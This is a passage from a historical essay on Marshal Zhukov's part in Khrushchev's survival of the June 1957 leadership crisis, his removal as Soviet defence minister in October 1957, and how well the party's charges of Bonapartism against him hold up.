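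Zhukov took Khrushchev's side. With Mikoyan, Furtseva and Brezhnev, he demanded that the whole Presidium meet and that the question then go to a plenum. After a long argument he said that they would otherwise walk out, and Bulganin put the session off until the next day. Khrushchev's son Sergei later said the session was adjourned because the leaders were due at a reception that evening and Furtseva had announced that she had an appointment at six. Both accounts may be right. In either case, the delay badly damaged the plan of Khrushchev's opponents, which relied on finishing in one afternoon while his allies were away.

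On Wednesday Zhukov arrived with documents from the archives of the Central Committee and the Military Collegium, the branch of the Supreme Court that had tried many victims of the purges. The documents implicated Malenkov, Molotov and Kaganovich in the repressions, and did more harm than anything Zhukov said about troops. Participants recalled that he was the first to raise the matter and that the figures for the killings outraged the men he was accusing. The meeting had begun as a complaint about Khrushchev's manners and policies, but now his accusers had to defend their own past.

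Zhukov's support for Khrushchev had limits. When the sessions deadlocked, Khrushchev's opponents proposed abolishing the post of First Secretary. Zhukov agreed that this was worth discussing and suggested that Khrushchev might become a secretary "for general questions". Four of the opponents confirmed this at the plenum. Zhukov said there that he had only wanted a discussion and had never wanted to remove Khrushchev. He left the episode out of his memoirs. He may have been looking for a way out of the deadlock, but in October his accusers cited the episode as a sign of disloyalty.

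### Konev's delegation and the aircraft

The deadlock lasted until Friday 21 June, when about twenty Central Committee members came to the Presidium's door with a petition from 56 members. Nikolai Ignatov, the party chief of the Gorky region, and Marshal Ivan Konev, Zhukov's first deputy, led the group. They demanded that the Presidium admit them and put the leadership question to a plenum. According to Bohlen, Bulganin had posted guards around the building with orders to let nobody through without his permission. Brown mentions a report that Serov got the delegation past the guards.

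Several other commanders, among them Marshals Rodion Malinovsky and Vasily Sokolovsky, had written to the Central Committee to ask for a plenum. Konev gave an improbably innocent explanation, saying that he and his colleagues had grown anxious because their minister had been in meetings for four days, away from important business. As members of the Central Committee, the commanders had a right to ask for a plenum, which could lawfully settle the dispute. But they also commanded the army, and the men in the room noticed. One of Khrushchev's supporters told the plenum that Khrushchev's opponents turned from lions into rabbits when they heard the officers' names.

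By that evening 86 members had gathered in the Kremlin's Sverdlov Hall. Abramova writes that Defence Ministry and KGB aircraft had helped to assemble them quickly. Bohlen reported the planes only as a rumour in 1962, and Zhukov did not mention them in his speech to the plenum, but later accounts generally accept that they were used. Zhukov had wanted Serov dismissed but was now working with him, and Kaganovich remembered Khrushchev striding into the hall with both men beside him.

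Speed probably mattered a lot. Mikoyan told the plenum that two or three hours could have changed history, since its members had arrived just in time to prevent an almost irreversible decision. He was arguing for the winning side and may have exaggerated. Still, if the Presidium had announced Khrushchev's resignation before the provincial party secretaries reached Moscow, they would have had the much harder task of overturning a decision already made.

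### The remark about tanks

The delegation's arrival caused an uproar in the Presidium. In the unedited transcript, Khrushchev recalls his opponents shouting that people could surround them with tanks next. He recalls telling them to calm down, because these were members of the Central Committee, not tanks. He said Zhukov protested "as minister of defence" against this slander, because tanks could move only on Zhukov's order. Witnesses disagreed about who had first mentioned tanks. Several blamed Kliment Voroshilov, the elderly head of state, who denied it, and Saburov apparently had the same fear. Molotov is said to have wagged a finger at Zhukov, who replied that he had worn a uniform for forty years and did not deserve such distrust.

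In this version Zhukov is offering reassurance that there were no tanks, since he had given no order. Khrushchev evidently liked the remark, because he repeated it twice more at the plenum. The printed transcript leaves out all three mentions.

Other versions make him sound more menacing. In Mikoyan's later account, Molotov walked past Zhukov at the entrance to a Kremlin hall and said that Zhukov had probably received orders to send in the tanks as well. Zhukov answered firmly that they would move only on his order. By the autumn the story had reached the West as a threat. In Time's *How the Deed Was Done*, an angry civilian asks Zhukov whether he has brought his tanks, and he replies, "If tanks are needed, I will lead them." This version is the least reliable, because Time introduced it with "so the story goes" and the answer means almost the opposite of the one in the transcript.

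In October Mikoyan complained that, by Zhukov's account, the tanks would move on the minister's orders, not the Central Committee's. He had a point in principle, because a minister should order troops to move only to carry out the political leadership's decisions, and Zhukov's statement did not mention the leadership. But the statement correctly described the chain of command, and nobody on Khrushchev's side seems to have objected to it in June.

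In June there was no agreed political leadership for the army to obey. The Presidium was the country's ruling body, and if its majority had ordered Zhukov to bring in a regiment and keep Central Committee members out of the Kremlin, a minister who followed instructions would have done it. Khrushchev was safe from such an order because the army would not move its tanks without Zhukov's agreement. For the same reason, after Khrushchev won, he could not be sure of moving them himself if Zhukov disagreed.

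### The threat to appeal to the army

Zhukov is also supposed to have told the Presidium that he would appeal directly to the army and the people. Abramova found that this claim grew in successive accounts.

| Occasion | What Zhukov had supposedly told the Presidium |
|---|---|
| June plenum, earliest account | His side would leave and take no part in the discussion |
| June plenum, Zhukov's own speech | They would go to the Central Committee and tell the people (someone added the words about the people to the transcript later) |
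| Party meetings in Borisov and Moscow, July 1957 | If the opponents persisted, he would appeal to the people and the army, who would support him |
| October plenum | He would go over the group's head to the army's party organisations and, he thought, to local ones |
| Later recollections | He would refuse to obey and appeal to the party through the army's party organisations; in another version, to the army and the people |

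Abramova concludes that Zhukov probably threatened only to walk out and go to the Central Committee's members. It emerged at the October plenum that he had said nothing stronger in the Presidium, and Furtseva, who had been in the room, confirmed the threat to leave. Abramova's conclusion seems right, because the earliest account is the mildest and Zhukov had an obvious motive to embellish it. He admitted in October that he had wanted to praise himself a little.

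The Central Committee was formally above the Presidium, so any member of the leadership could reasonably ask it to decide, whereas an appeal to the army would have made soldiers the judges of a quarrel within the party. In his October version of the threat, Zhukov tried to make such an appeal sound respectable by sending it through the army's party organisations, which he had forbidden to criticise their commanders a year earlier. He almost certainly did not make the threat when it could have affected the outcome, but made it up or embellished it afterwards in front of party audiences. His colleagues could fairly wonder why he wanted people to believe it.

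### How decisive he was

Abramova calls the army the deciding factor in Khrushchev's victory. Her case is strongest for the first day, when both camps wanted to know Zhukov's position and Khrushchev's opponents missed their best chance after he had declared it. By contrast, the CIA study of 1959 argued that people at the time had considerably exaggerated Zhukov's role, overrated his personal following in the forces, and forgotten how thoroughly party and security agents had penetrated them.

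The CIA's analysts, who did not have the plenum transcript, underrated Zhukov as a politician. As late as 1962, Bohlen had only a report that Zhukov appeared towards the end of the plenum. He actually spoke second, immediately after Suslov, and read out the evidence about the purges again, which put the accusers on the defensive before any of them had spoken. The transcript gives no reason to think the analysts were wrong about the troops. Nothing in it indicates that any unit received an order or that Zhukov tested whether his officers would follow him against the Presidium.

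Brown thinks historians have given Furtseva too little credit. She had the connections to organise a rescue because she was a candidate member of the Presidium, worked in the Central Committee's secretariat and ran the Moscow party. Bohlen also reported that most accounts gave her a major part in alerting members and summoning them to the capital. Nobody has settled whether she telephoned Zhukov herself, and the story that she held up the Presidium with a six-hour speech is hearsay.

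Furtseva's rivals for the credit are not reliable either. Mikoyan wrote in his memoirs that he had saved Khrushchev and that Furtseva's role was insignificant. Brezhnev helped edit the transcript that described his own actions. Khrushchev cast himself as the hero in the account he gave the Yugoslav ambassador, while Zhukov claimed that Khrushchev had begged him to save the situation and promised never to forget it. But Brown's evidence weakens the legend that Khrushchev triumphed alone more than it weakens the case for Zhukov, since Furtseva's first idea in the emergency was to send for Zhukov.

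The Central Committee's vote decided the outcome, and Khrushchev had spent years filling the committee with his own people. Bohlen estimated that about a third of the 309 people at the plenum clearly owed him their careers. If the members had been hostile, flying them to Moscow would only have hastened his fall. It therefore goes too far to say that the army decided the result. More probably, Zhukov helped to win time for the Central Committee to meet, and his refusal to join the majority against Khrushchev left them with no force to prevent the meeting. Khrushchev might well have lost on the first evening without him.

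### Promotion, Leningrad and his allies' alarm

On 29 June the plenum elected Zhukov a full member of the Presidium. Abramova sees this as a reward for his help. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1957) of 5 July also pointed to his great popularity and his apparently good working relations with Khrushchev. It noted that, unlike many other new members, he did not owe his rise to political patronage and was unlikely to be a rubber stamp. His election gave a vote in the Presidium to the head of the institution it most needed to control, and Khrushchev had less hold over him than over almost any other member.

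In mid-July Zhukov went to Leningrad for the navy's annual holiday, where large crowds cheered him. His first speeches were fairly conventional. He criticised the anti-party group and said that the armed forces would always defend the interests of the socialist state. At the Bolshevik factory on 15 July he went further, saying that the group had resisted calling to account those mainly responsible for past violations of the law, and that its members had lost the right even to call themselves Communists. The plenum had removed the leaders from the Central Committee but left them in the party, so he was asking for more than his colleagues had agreed to. The CIA analysts noticed that the published text was short and jumped oddly between topics, and suspected that his actual remarks had been harsher.

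Zhukov ended his Leningrad speech by assuring the workers that the army and navy were always ready to carry out the will of their people. Abramova argues that these words, coming after an attack on the defeated group, presented the army as the guarantor of stability in the party and the country. That reading relies heavily on a stock phrase. Earlier that month Zhukov had told Communists from his ministry and the Moscow garrison that the forces would answer the first call of the party and the government, which was entirely orthodox. But his colleagues also knew what he had been saying about an appeal to the army, and this may have changed how they heard the Leningrad speech.

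His demand for a reckoning with the past was probably more alarming. At the plenum he had said that other former members of Stalin's Politburo shared the guilt for the repressions, though they had earned the party's trust by their honesty. He meant this kindly, but it reminded Khrushchev and Mikoyan that their safety depended on a distinction Zhukov had drawn and could change. Khrushchev had admitted at the same plenum to denouncing innocent men as traitors, saying he had believed what others told him, while Zhukov claimed never to have sent anyone to be shot and invited the delegates to check.

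Zhukov was an uncomfortable ally for Khrushchev. In June he had been willing to discuss abolishing Khrushchev's post and had helped to defeat a majority of the Presidium, and nothing obliged him to side with Khrushchev again. Party leaders saw the army as an instrument to use when they needed it, as they had against Beria, but this time the defence minister had decided for himself which of them to support.

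The June leadership fight gave Khrushchev a motive for removing Zhukov, but there is no good evidence that he had decided to do it by the time of the Leningrad speeches. He promoted Zhukov and kept him in charge of the army for four more months, and the CIA analysts found signs that he enjoyed having an internationally famous hero beside him. Time was relying on hindsight when it concluded that Khrushchev must have known from the moment of the rescue that he had to destroy Zhukov.

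## How the party removed Zhukov in October 1957

Zhukov left Moscow on 4 October 1957 for an official visit to Yugoslavia. While he was away, his colleagues turned much of the high command against him, acting in an order that gave the officers little chance to object. They removed him as defence minister on 26 October, the day he returned.

### Three weeks abroad

The trip had an innocent origin. Zhukov was returning a visit that the Yugoslav defence minister, Ivan Gošnjak, had made to the Soviet Union in June. On the way he stopped at Yalta, where Khrushchev was on holiday. CIA analysts found no sign that anything said there turned Khrushchev against Zhukov. On 7 October, back in Moscow, Khrushchev told James Reston of the New York Times, without being asked, that he was disappointed the United States had turned down a visit by Zhukov.

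Either Khrushchev still meant to keep Zhukov as minister or he was hiding his intentions. The CIA analysts thought he probably changed his mind between the interview and 12 October, when the news agency TASS announced that Zhukov would go on to Albania. Bregeda, who worked from party archives, writes that Khrushchev had been waiting for Zhukov to go abroad. That would explain why the removal went so smoothly, but it is an inference from the order of events. The trip would have been just as convenient if Khrushchev had only just decided to remove him.

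It is also unclear who wanted the Albanian visit. Time reported that Zhukov unexpectedly received orders to go there. The CIA analysts considered this possible, but also wondered whether he had prolonged the trip himself, refusing to come home until the leaders had settled his quarrel with Zheltov, the head of the Main Political Directorate. The first version is more plausible, because a minister could hardly arrange a state visit alone. The extension helped Khrushchev. Zhukov flew from Belgrade to Albania on 17 October and stayed for more than a week. Without the extension, he would have been in Moscow, with a vote in the Presidium and control of the ministry, when the Presidium discussed the state of the army on 19 October.

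Khrushchev first had to win over the commanders. While Zhukov was abroad, Khrushchev met members of the high command at army exercises in the Kiev military district to prepare them for the minister's removal. Senior officers had an ordinary reason to attend the exercises, so he did not need to summon them to the Kremlin. Talking to them was still a risk, since any of them could have warned Zhukov.

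There were some signs of this in Moscow. On 16 October Western observers noticed heavier traffic than usual around the Kremlin, and rumours spread that the Central Committee was in session. It was not, but there were several high-level meetings at party headquarters. The same day the army newspaper *Red Star* carried an editorial on the party's role in guiding and supervising the military. Other editorials in the military press credited the party's leadership, not the generals, with winning the war.

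### A resolution that did not name him

On 19 October the Presidium adopted the resolution "On Improving Party-Political Work in the Soviet Army and Navy". It decided to telegraph the text to the military districts and to hold activists' meetings there on 22 and 23 October. A Central Committee letter, also dated 19 October, criticised the Defence Ministry's leadership for inadequate political training but did not name Zhukov.

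The CIA analysts took the omission as a sign that the leaders had not yet decided what to do with Zhukov. The omission also helped the leaders. Officers had heard complaints about poor political training for years and could agree with another one without feeling that they were turning on Zhukov. Once they had agreed in public, they would find it hard to object when the leaders blamed him a few days later. No document gives this as the reason for the omission, but the meetings had that effect.

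The other Presidium members had discussed Zhukov's ministry without him, although in June he had insisted, for Khrushchev's sake, that the whole Presidium must meet. Some party members noticed the irregularity. At a meeting in the Lviv region after the plenum, somebody asked why the Presidium had considered the matter in Zhukov's absence.

The leaders sent members and candidate members of the Presidium to explain the resolution at the district meetings in person, rather than leaving the meetings to the political officers. Aleksei Kirichenko, the head of the Ukrainian party, addressed the Kiev district on 22 October and the Black Sea Fleet the next day, while Anastas Mikoyan spoke to the Odessa district. Bregeda calls this unprecedented pressure on the army's party workers and attributes it to fear that the army would defend Zhukov. A district commander at such a meeting had to show which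 side he was on in front of his subordinates and a member of the country's ruling body. The Presidium speakers also committed themselves, so they could not easily change sides once Zhukov came home.

Khrushchev himself spoke to officers of the Moscow military district on 24 and 25 October, and he criticized Zhukov by name. He accused him of overemphasizing one-man command, failing to tell the Central Committee what he was doing and not letting his subordinates contact it. He also told the officers that General Sergei Shtemenko had lost his post as head of military intelligence because he had reported only to Zhukov. Someone at the 24 October meeting said that Zhukov had wanted to display a portrait of himself liberating Berlin on a white horse. The district included the troops nearest the Kremlin, and their officers heard Khrushchev denounce the minister while Zhukov was still in Albania.

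Western attachés saw many senior officers going in and out of the Kremlin on the nights of 22, 23 and 24 October. The CIA analysts concluded that the leaders made the final decision to dismiss Zhukov on or just before 22 October. That is probably when they formally agreed to it, but the conversations near Kiev suggest that Khrushchev had decided earlier.

### The return

TASS and Radio Moscow reported Zhukov's arrival on the afternoon of 26 October with the usual courtesies for a member of the leadership. At the airfield he learned that he was to go straight to a Presidium session, where his colleagues read him a long list of accusations. They removed him as defense minister and gave the post to Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, who had commanded the ground forces under him.

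The session was apparently stormy. Khrushchev and the others were due at an Iranian reception at six o'clock, but they put it off until seven and arrived at eight. There Khrushchev told a Western correspondent a fable about a humble little Jew called Pinya, who proved braver in a moment of danger than a burly anarchist. The CIA analysts suspected that Pinya stood for Khrushchev and the anarchist for Zhukov.

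The public announcement gave only Zhukov's dismissal and the name of his successor. Time's *Convulsion in the Kremlin* (1957) noted that it lacked even the customary mention of "other duties". By the next morning, *Pravda* had cut the report of Zhukov's arrival to three lines. Diplomats quoted in the Associated Press's *Zhukov Removal Interpreted as Downfall Rather Than Promotion* (1957) called the move audacious and surprising, and thought it reflected Khrushchev's supreme confidence. Others thought Zhukov might soon be promoted. Many Soviet soldiers guessed the same, expecting him to become premier or command the joint forces of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

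Such guesses were reasonable, because Communist newspapers in Europe had been writing that an important new post awaited him. According to Time, Khrushchev offered him something like a deputy premiership and had to crush him only because he refused it. The CIA analysts thought such an offer possible, and it would explain the week between his dismissal as minister and the announcement that he had lost his party posts. But the evidence for it is circumstantial. The analysts also gave a simpler explanation, that the party needed the week to hold a plenum and organise the meetings that would endorse it. On 29 October Khrushchev was still saying that Zhukov would get work suited to his qualifications and experience, much as he had said of Molotov in July.

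### The plenum of 28 and 29 October

Under party rules, only the Central Committee could remove Zhukov from the Presidium. It met on 28 and 29 October, when his dismissal as defence minister and his successor's appointment were already public. On the first day, the Associated Press' *Khrushchev Plans Zhukov Purge, Moscow Correspondents Report* (1957) relayed premature reports from Western diplomats that he had lost his Presidium seat.

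Of the 27 speakers, 16 were military men. Soldiers had only a handful of seats on the Central Committee, so the organisers evidently wanted the condemnation to come from the army. By *Pravda*'s count, eight marshals, three generals and an admiral attacked Zhukov, including Malinovsky, Ivan Konev, Vasily Sokolovsky, Konstantin Rokossovsky and Semyon Timoshenko. The first three had helped Zhukov to save Khrushchev only four months earlier, in June.

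Konev made the fullest military case against Zhukov in a *Pravda* article on 3 November. *Admission of Mistakes* (N.Z. Press Association, 1957) reported that he blamed both Stalin and Zhukov for the army's unreadiness when Germany attacked in 1941. He also said that Zhukov had failed to destroy the German forces after Stalingrad and had hushed up his own errors in the assault on Berlin. Konev was not a disinterested critic, since his troops had raced Zhukov's to Berlin in 1945 and he had replaced Zhukov as commander of the ground forces in 1946.

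Zhukov spoke twice. According to an article printed beside Russell's *Defend peace, end all nuclear tests* (1957) in the *Pacific Tribune*, a Canadian communist weekly, he first tried to justify himself but gave way after hearing his colleagues. "The present plenum has been an important party lesson for me," he said, and he promised to correct his faults. He reminded the members that he had never accepted his expulsion from the Central Committee in 1946, or the charges behind it, but he said this time was different and admitted his mistakes.

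The quotations come from *Pravda*, which naturally chose the humblest ones, so it is hard to tell how much he meant. He had already lost the ministry and could not win the vote, but he still had his rank and his party card. Speakers at several party meetings proposed taking away one or the other, and an admission was the best way to keep them. The plenum then voted unanimously to remove him from the Presidium and the Central Committee. According to *Pravda*, Zhukov voted for his own removal from the Presidium. The CIA analysts also heard that the organisers had polled the military men separately and all had voted against him.

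### What the party told the public

Bregeda lists six charges from the plenum. The table compares them with what Soviet citizens heard or read on 2 and 3 November.

| Charge at the plenum | Public version |
|---|---|
| Taking the armed forces out of the Central Committee's control | Published in general terms |
| Usurping the Central Committee's powers by regulating party organisations in Order No. 0090 | Order not mentioned |
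| Gathering unlimited power in the ministry in order to set up a dictatorship: designs on the border and internal troops, and an intelligence school that the Central Committee had not approved | Kept secret |
| Adventurism: criticising relations with Yugoslavia, and holding his own views on a future war | The word "adventurism" published without the details |
| A cult of his own personality | Published, with examples from the war |
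| Harshness and rudeness to subordinates | Not in the resolution, but reported in *Pravda* |

The published charges against Zhukov concerned party control of the army, his cult of personality, and adventurism in foreign policy and in running the ministry. Bregeda writes that only the first two were published, but the third appears in the TASS text printed in the *Pacific Tribune*. More importantly, the party left out the charge of dictatorship, the only one that came close to describing a coup. The historian V. Naumov, whom Bregeda quotes, noted that the resolution was mainly about Zhukov although its title referred only to political work, and concluded that the Central Committee was afraid of how the country would react.

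Party members heard the news first, through a closed letter about the plenum that went out to party organisations on 31 October. According to a Soviet informant in the CIA's *CC/CPSU Letter Concerning Removal of Zhukov as Minister of Defense* (1957), the letter's full text was substantially the same as what the newspapers printed. This is compatible with Naumov's account, which compared the published resolution with the accusations made at the plenum. If both are right, even the Communists who heard the letter at closed meetings did not learn about the gravest charge.

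Everyone else heard on the evening of 2 November, when Moscow Radio read out the resolution on its main news bulletin, and the newspapers carried the text the next day. N.Z. Press Association's *Zhukov News Released* (1957) reported that nobody had seen Zhukov in public since his return, and that the party's secretariat had instructions to find him other work. Bregeda thinks the leaders timed the announcement to soften the reaction, just before the fortieth anniversary of the revolution and after the launch of the second Soviet satellite. The anniversary may have helped, but the satellite went up in the early hours of 3 November, after the broadcast, so it could have distracted only the newspaper readers.

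The CIA analysts also thought it quite possible that Soviet leaders were happy for Western observers to blame Zhukov for the dangerous policy in the Syrian crisis. The Soviet press had spent weeks accusing Turkey of planning to attack Syria, but on 29 October, during the plenum, Khrushchev and Mikoyan turned up unexpectedly and in good humour at a reception in the Turkish embassy. No Soviet source, however, connected Zhukov's adventurism with the crisis.

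### Unanimity in the meeting hall

The party then organised meetings across the country to approve Zhukov's removal. In Ukraine, between 31 October and 5 November, more than 265,000 Communists attended activists' meetings of regions, towns, military districts, garrisons and the fleet, and 11,900 of them spoke. Local party organisations outside the army held another 44,894 meetings, attended by 816,800 people, of whom 256,600 spoke. These local meetings averaged about 18 people, and nearly a third of those attending spoke. Such a high proportion suggests that members were expected to speak, and many of the published speeches used identical phrases.

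Open dissent was rare. At a factory in Konotop, a storeman named Artemov said he could not be sure of the speaker's facts without a transcript of the plenum, and abstained. At a food plant in the Chernivtsi region, a reserve major named Stonnikov interrupted the reading of the closed letter at Timoshenko's speech to say that Timoshenko had surrendered Ukraine and Zhukov had beaten the Germans.

Asking questions was safer than objecting. Some people asked whether Zhukov had belonged to the anti-party group, or what to do with his portraits. Someone in Vinnytsia asked why the party never told people about a leader's errors at the time, but only after each crisis, when the matter was already settled. It had done this with Stalin's cult, the anti-party group and now Zhukov.

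Much of the criticism from the forces was nevertheless sincere, as its specific detail shows. The Black Sea Fleet was the most hostile. Its officers resented Zhukov's decisions to make Sevastopol an open city, to reassess every officer in the fleet and to discharge men serving beyond their term. General Serbin, head of the political section of the fleet's air arm, accused Zhukov of adventurism for trying to take aircraft away from the navy. A Communist named Golubev proposed revoking the decree that awarded Zhukov his fourth gold star as a Hero of the Soviet Union.

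Other officers remembered personal slights. General Radzievsky, who commanded the Odessa district, told a meeting that he and the fleet's commander had gone to greet Khrushchev in the Crimea in 1957, and that Zhukov had dressed them down when he found out. He also complained of humiliation and insults on a trip with Zhukov to Yugoslavia and Albania. Retired officers told similar stories, including a former adjutant from the Khalkhin Gol campaign who said that Zhukov had always carried a stick and often hit his men with it.

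### What officers said in private

In private, officers were much less hostile to Zhukov, partly because they agreed with him about the political officers. Some also could not understand his fall. Colonel Sheremet, who ran the rear services of the Kiev district, asked how a man could receive a fourth gold star and a seat in the Presidium and lose his ministry so soon afterwards.

Bregeda found the most discontent in the Carpathian military district, on the western border. Lieutenant Kalmykov, a platoon commander there, thought it absurd for lieutenants to pick apart a great general. He said Khrushchev had already removed Molotov and Malenkov, and now Zhukov, and wondered whether he would break his neck over it. Major Zorin, an instructor at the military school in Chernivtsi, told fellow officers that without Zhukov, Malenkov and his friends would have won the majority, with the press under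 their control, and Khrushchev would have been in the anti-party group.

The Carpathian district had held no meetings on the Zhukov case before the plenum, which Bregeda gives as the reason for the discontent. This is plausible, because officers in Kiev and Odessa had a week to get used to the idea that something was wrong in the ministry, while those in the Carpathians learned of the charges against Zhukov and his punishment at the same time. But the explanation rests on one district, and other things may have mattered too. The district's commander, General Pavel Batov, had spoken against Zhukov at the plenum, but his subordinates plainly did not all share his view.

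These remarks survive because somebody reported them to the party. They show that some officers grumbled to friends, but not how many. None of those quoted suggested doing anything about it. Ordinary soldiers, most of whom were not party members and had not heard the closed letter, seem to have been more bewildered than angry. One, who had thought Zhukov a great man, asked, "Who can we believe now?"

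Civilians took the news more calmly, except in Odessa, where people fondly remembered the campaign against crime Zhukov had led as district commander. A mechanic in the port thought the country could have forgiven him a few mistakes, given his services. Workers in a ship-repair yard guessed he was going to direct operations if war broke out in Syria.

### Why no commander resisted

The matter was over by mid-November, though Deutscher, writing then, was still unsure whether Zhukov and his supporters would have to accept defeat or could fight back. The CIA analysts found no protest by any major commander at the meetings after the plenum, and the high command changed remarkably little.

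The party leaders knew of one senior officer who had resisted, and he only delayed a letter and moved no troops. Khrushchev complained in Moscow that the commander of a Central Asian district had refused to come back from holiday to circulate the letter of 19 October, and had told his chief political officer to do nothing about it. This was probably General Luchinsky of the Turkestan district, who later lost his command.

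Rokossovsky spoke against Zhukov at the plenum in Moscow, though some Western reports treated him as another casualty because news of his transfer to the Caucasus had appeared the week before, on 23 October. He does not seem to have reached his new headquarters in Tbilisi until 6 November. The CIA analysts thought the appointment was meant to put pressure on Turkey.

Zhukov's harsh treatment of his officers had lost him much of the loyalty he might have expected. According to one report, he had retired a colonel on the general staff for being overweight and missing physical training. Khrushchev gave the colonel his job back, and the ministry's new leaders also repealed one of Zhukov's disciplinary orders as too severe. Zhukov's departure made life easier for many officers, even if they agreed with him about political officers.

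Zhukov's most senior colleagues had more to gain, and Malinovsky replaced him as defense minister. Time's *The Fellow Traveler* recounts that Malinovsky was soon calling his former chief a "fresh-baked Bonaparte", and repeats a story that he had never forgiven Zhukov for taking over his slow offensive in Romania in 1944. The article presents ambition as a likelier motive than the grudge. Konev attacked Zhukov so bitterly that other commanders snubbed him at the anniversary reception a few days later. The CIA analysts took the snub as distaste for Konev's conduct, since there was little other sign of sympathy for Zhukov.

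Some marshals joined in out of ambition and resentment, and the rest probably stayed silent because of the sequence of events. While Zhukov was abroad, he could not call his commanders together, answer the accusations or find out who still supported him. His deputies, including Konev and Malinovsky, were running the ministry. By the time he returned, the commanders who had attended the district meetings had heard a Presidium member criticise the ministry and had mostly endorsed the criticism. To resist on 26 October, an officer would have had to contradict himself without knowing whether anyone would follow, while political officers and the KGB watched him.

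Zhukov did not ask anyone to resist. He went to the Presidium when his colleagues sent for him, argued his case at the plenum and then accepted the verdict. The army's obedience in October therefore shows that commanders would not move on their own initiative to save him, but it is unknown what they would have done if he had returned a week earlier and ordered them to resist.

### Retirement and surveillance

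Zhukov never received the promised "other work". In early 1958 the leadership retired him on a pension, at the age of 61. He kept his marshal's rank, his party membership and a country house outside Moscow. Soviet officials said so little about him that in June 1959 the CIA analysts had only persistent rumours of the pension. *The Purge of Marshal Zhukov* notes that the party said much more about the anti-party group. At a Ukrainian party congress in January 1959, Marshal Chuikov accused Zhukov of "revisionism", a grave charge of departing from Marxist doctrine, but nobody repeated it at the national congress that followed.

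The KGB watched Zhukov and collected what he said to his friends. In May 1963 its chairman, Vladimir Semichastny, sent Khrushchev a summary of Zhukov's remarks about the leadership and the official history of the war. The Presidium had Leonid Brezhnev and two other officials call Zhukov in and warn him to stop.

Khrushchev's colleagues deposed him in October 1964, and Brezhnev took his place. In May 1965, the audience at a Kremlin ceremony for the twentieth anniversary of victory gave Zhukov an ovation. He published his memoirs in 1969, after censors had extensively changed them, and died in June 1974 without holding another post.

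## How strong was the evidence of Bonapartism?

In closed session the party accused Zhukov of trying to set up a dictatorship, but a few months later it gave him a pension. In 1953 it had shot Beria, another minister it accused of trying to take power. Either the leaders had become much milder since then, or they did not believe their worst accusations against Zhukov.

The best evidence on Zhukov's alleged Bonapartism comes from the records of the October plenum, which Russian archivists opened to researchers in 1995. Mark Kramer and Vladislav Zubok, two of the first historians to use them, published their findings side by side in the 1998 *Bulletin* of the Cold War International History Project, an American research programme. Kramer thought the charges were "largely contrived" and saw no sign that fear of a coup led to the dismissal, but Zubok thought Khrushchev had serious grounds for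 suspecting a plot.

### The case against him

Suslov and Khrushchev told the plenum that Zhukov had been trying to take the army away from the party and "establish a one-man dictatorship in the armed forces". Running a ministry like a dictator might endanger the party, but it is a lesser charge than trying to take over the country, which would be treason. Khrushchev moved towards the more serious charge when he said that Zhukov wanted to put everything under the Defence Ministry, including the KGB and the Interior Ministry, and that in "another month or so" he would have been demanding the Central Committee as well. Mikoyan's complaint that Zhukov thought the tanks answered to the minister also hinted at it.

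The speeches contain the material for a fairly strong case against Zhukov. In June the leaders had discovered that a defence minister could decide a dispute among them by declining to help one side. The only other large bodies of troops in the country were the KGB's border troops and the Interior Ministry's internal troops, and Zhukov was said to want both. The KGB's officers were the leaders' main source of information about the army that was independent of him, and he wanted a soldier in charge of them. He was training saboteurs without telling the Central Committee. He was also more popular than any of his colleagues. Each of these facts might have an innocent explanation, but leaders who waited for proof of a coup would not have had it until the coup was under way.

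This argument rests on what a man in Zhukov's position could do, so it would be a good reason to move him to another job even if he were entirely loyal. But the accusers told the Central Committee that he had intended to seize power, and they needed evidence of his intentions to support that charge.

### Who called him Bonaparte

The party did not convict Zhukov of Bonapartism in October 1957, and the word is missing from the formal case. It is not among the six charges that Bregeda lists from the plenum or the three published charges that the CIA study of 1959 examined. Some speaker may well have used it, since the plenum papers run to several thousand pages.

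Western writers took up the idea of a Bonapartist threat almost at once. On 14 November Deutscher wrote that Khrushchev had sensed the threat of a "Bonapartist" coup (his inverted commas). By 1959 the idea was common enough for the CIA analysts to list it among the theories they rejected.

The best-known Soviet use of the label is Malinovsky's phrase about a "fresh-baked Bonaparte", which dates from after he took over Zhukov's ministry. Kletskov's 1962 thesis treated Zhukov's "Bonapartist" course as a fact. A year later the *Slavic Review* article *The Purge of Marshal Zhukov* listed "adventurism and Bonapartism" as one of four official charges, a list it compiled from the resolution, Konev's article and later statements. The label therefore seems to have become established after Zhukov had lost all his power. By then he could no longer answer it, and the leaders had probably learned little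 more about him.

Other comparisons were less grand. At the plenum Suslov said that only a "petty tyrant" would have cut back the Military Councils as Zhukov had. In October 1961 Filipp Golikov, then head of the Main Political Directorate, likened high-handed command to the behaviour of Sergeant Prishibeev, a retired soldier who bullies his village in a Chekhov story. Many officers who had served under Zhukov would have seen him more readily as a bully than as a Bonaparte.

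### What kind of hearing it was

A Central Committee plenum was a bad place to establish facts. Kramer shows that the Presidium always settled the outcome beforehand, except in June 1957. Officials sometimes drafted a resolution days in advance with the words "adopted unanimously" already in it. Kramer cites the resolution on Zhukov as an example.

He compares the meeting with the plenum of July 1953, where Beria's colleagues attacked him for policies they had started or strongly backed themselves. Historians who later believed those speeches got Beria's views on Germany badly wrong. The comparison is a fair warning, but it has limits because Beria was in prison while his colleagues denounced him, whereas Zhukov was in the hall, spoke twice and interrupted other speakers.

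Some witnesses had personal reasons to speak. Zheltov's report to the Presidium on 19 October helped set off the final moves against Zhukov, and the transcripts suggest that Zheltov mainly resented having been left off the Central Committee in 1956, for which he blamed Zhukov. Konev was anxious to protect himself. After a speaker mentioned his special friendship with Zhukov, he sent the Presidium a note saying it would be a "profound mistake" to think they had ever been particularly close. Khrushchev then began his own speech by clearing Konev.

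The printed record also differs from what speakers said at the plenum. Khrushchev told the plenum that no single official, not even the First Secretary, could take on all the functions of the Central Committee. Editors removed this sentence from the version sent to party officials. They were still working on the text in March 1958, when Khrushchev became premier as well as First Secretary, which may have made the sentence awkward.

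Zhukov told the plenum that he had had no warning. Three weeks earlier, he said, he had said goodbye to most of the Presidium, and they had talked "as though we were the closest of friends". He rejected the most lurid accusations and admitted to mistakes of the kind that any working official might make. He also told the members that they had not really gathered to go through individual offences. "In the end, the question here is political, not juridical," he said. He was right about the meeting, but judging the evidence of Bonapartism still requires examining the individual offences.

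### The school for saboteurs

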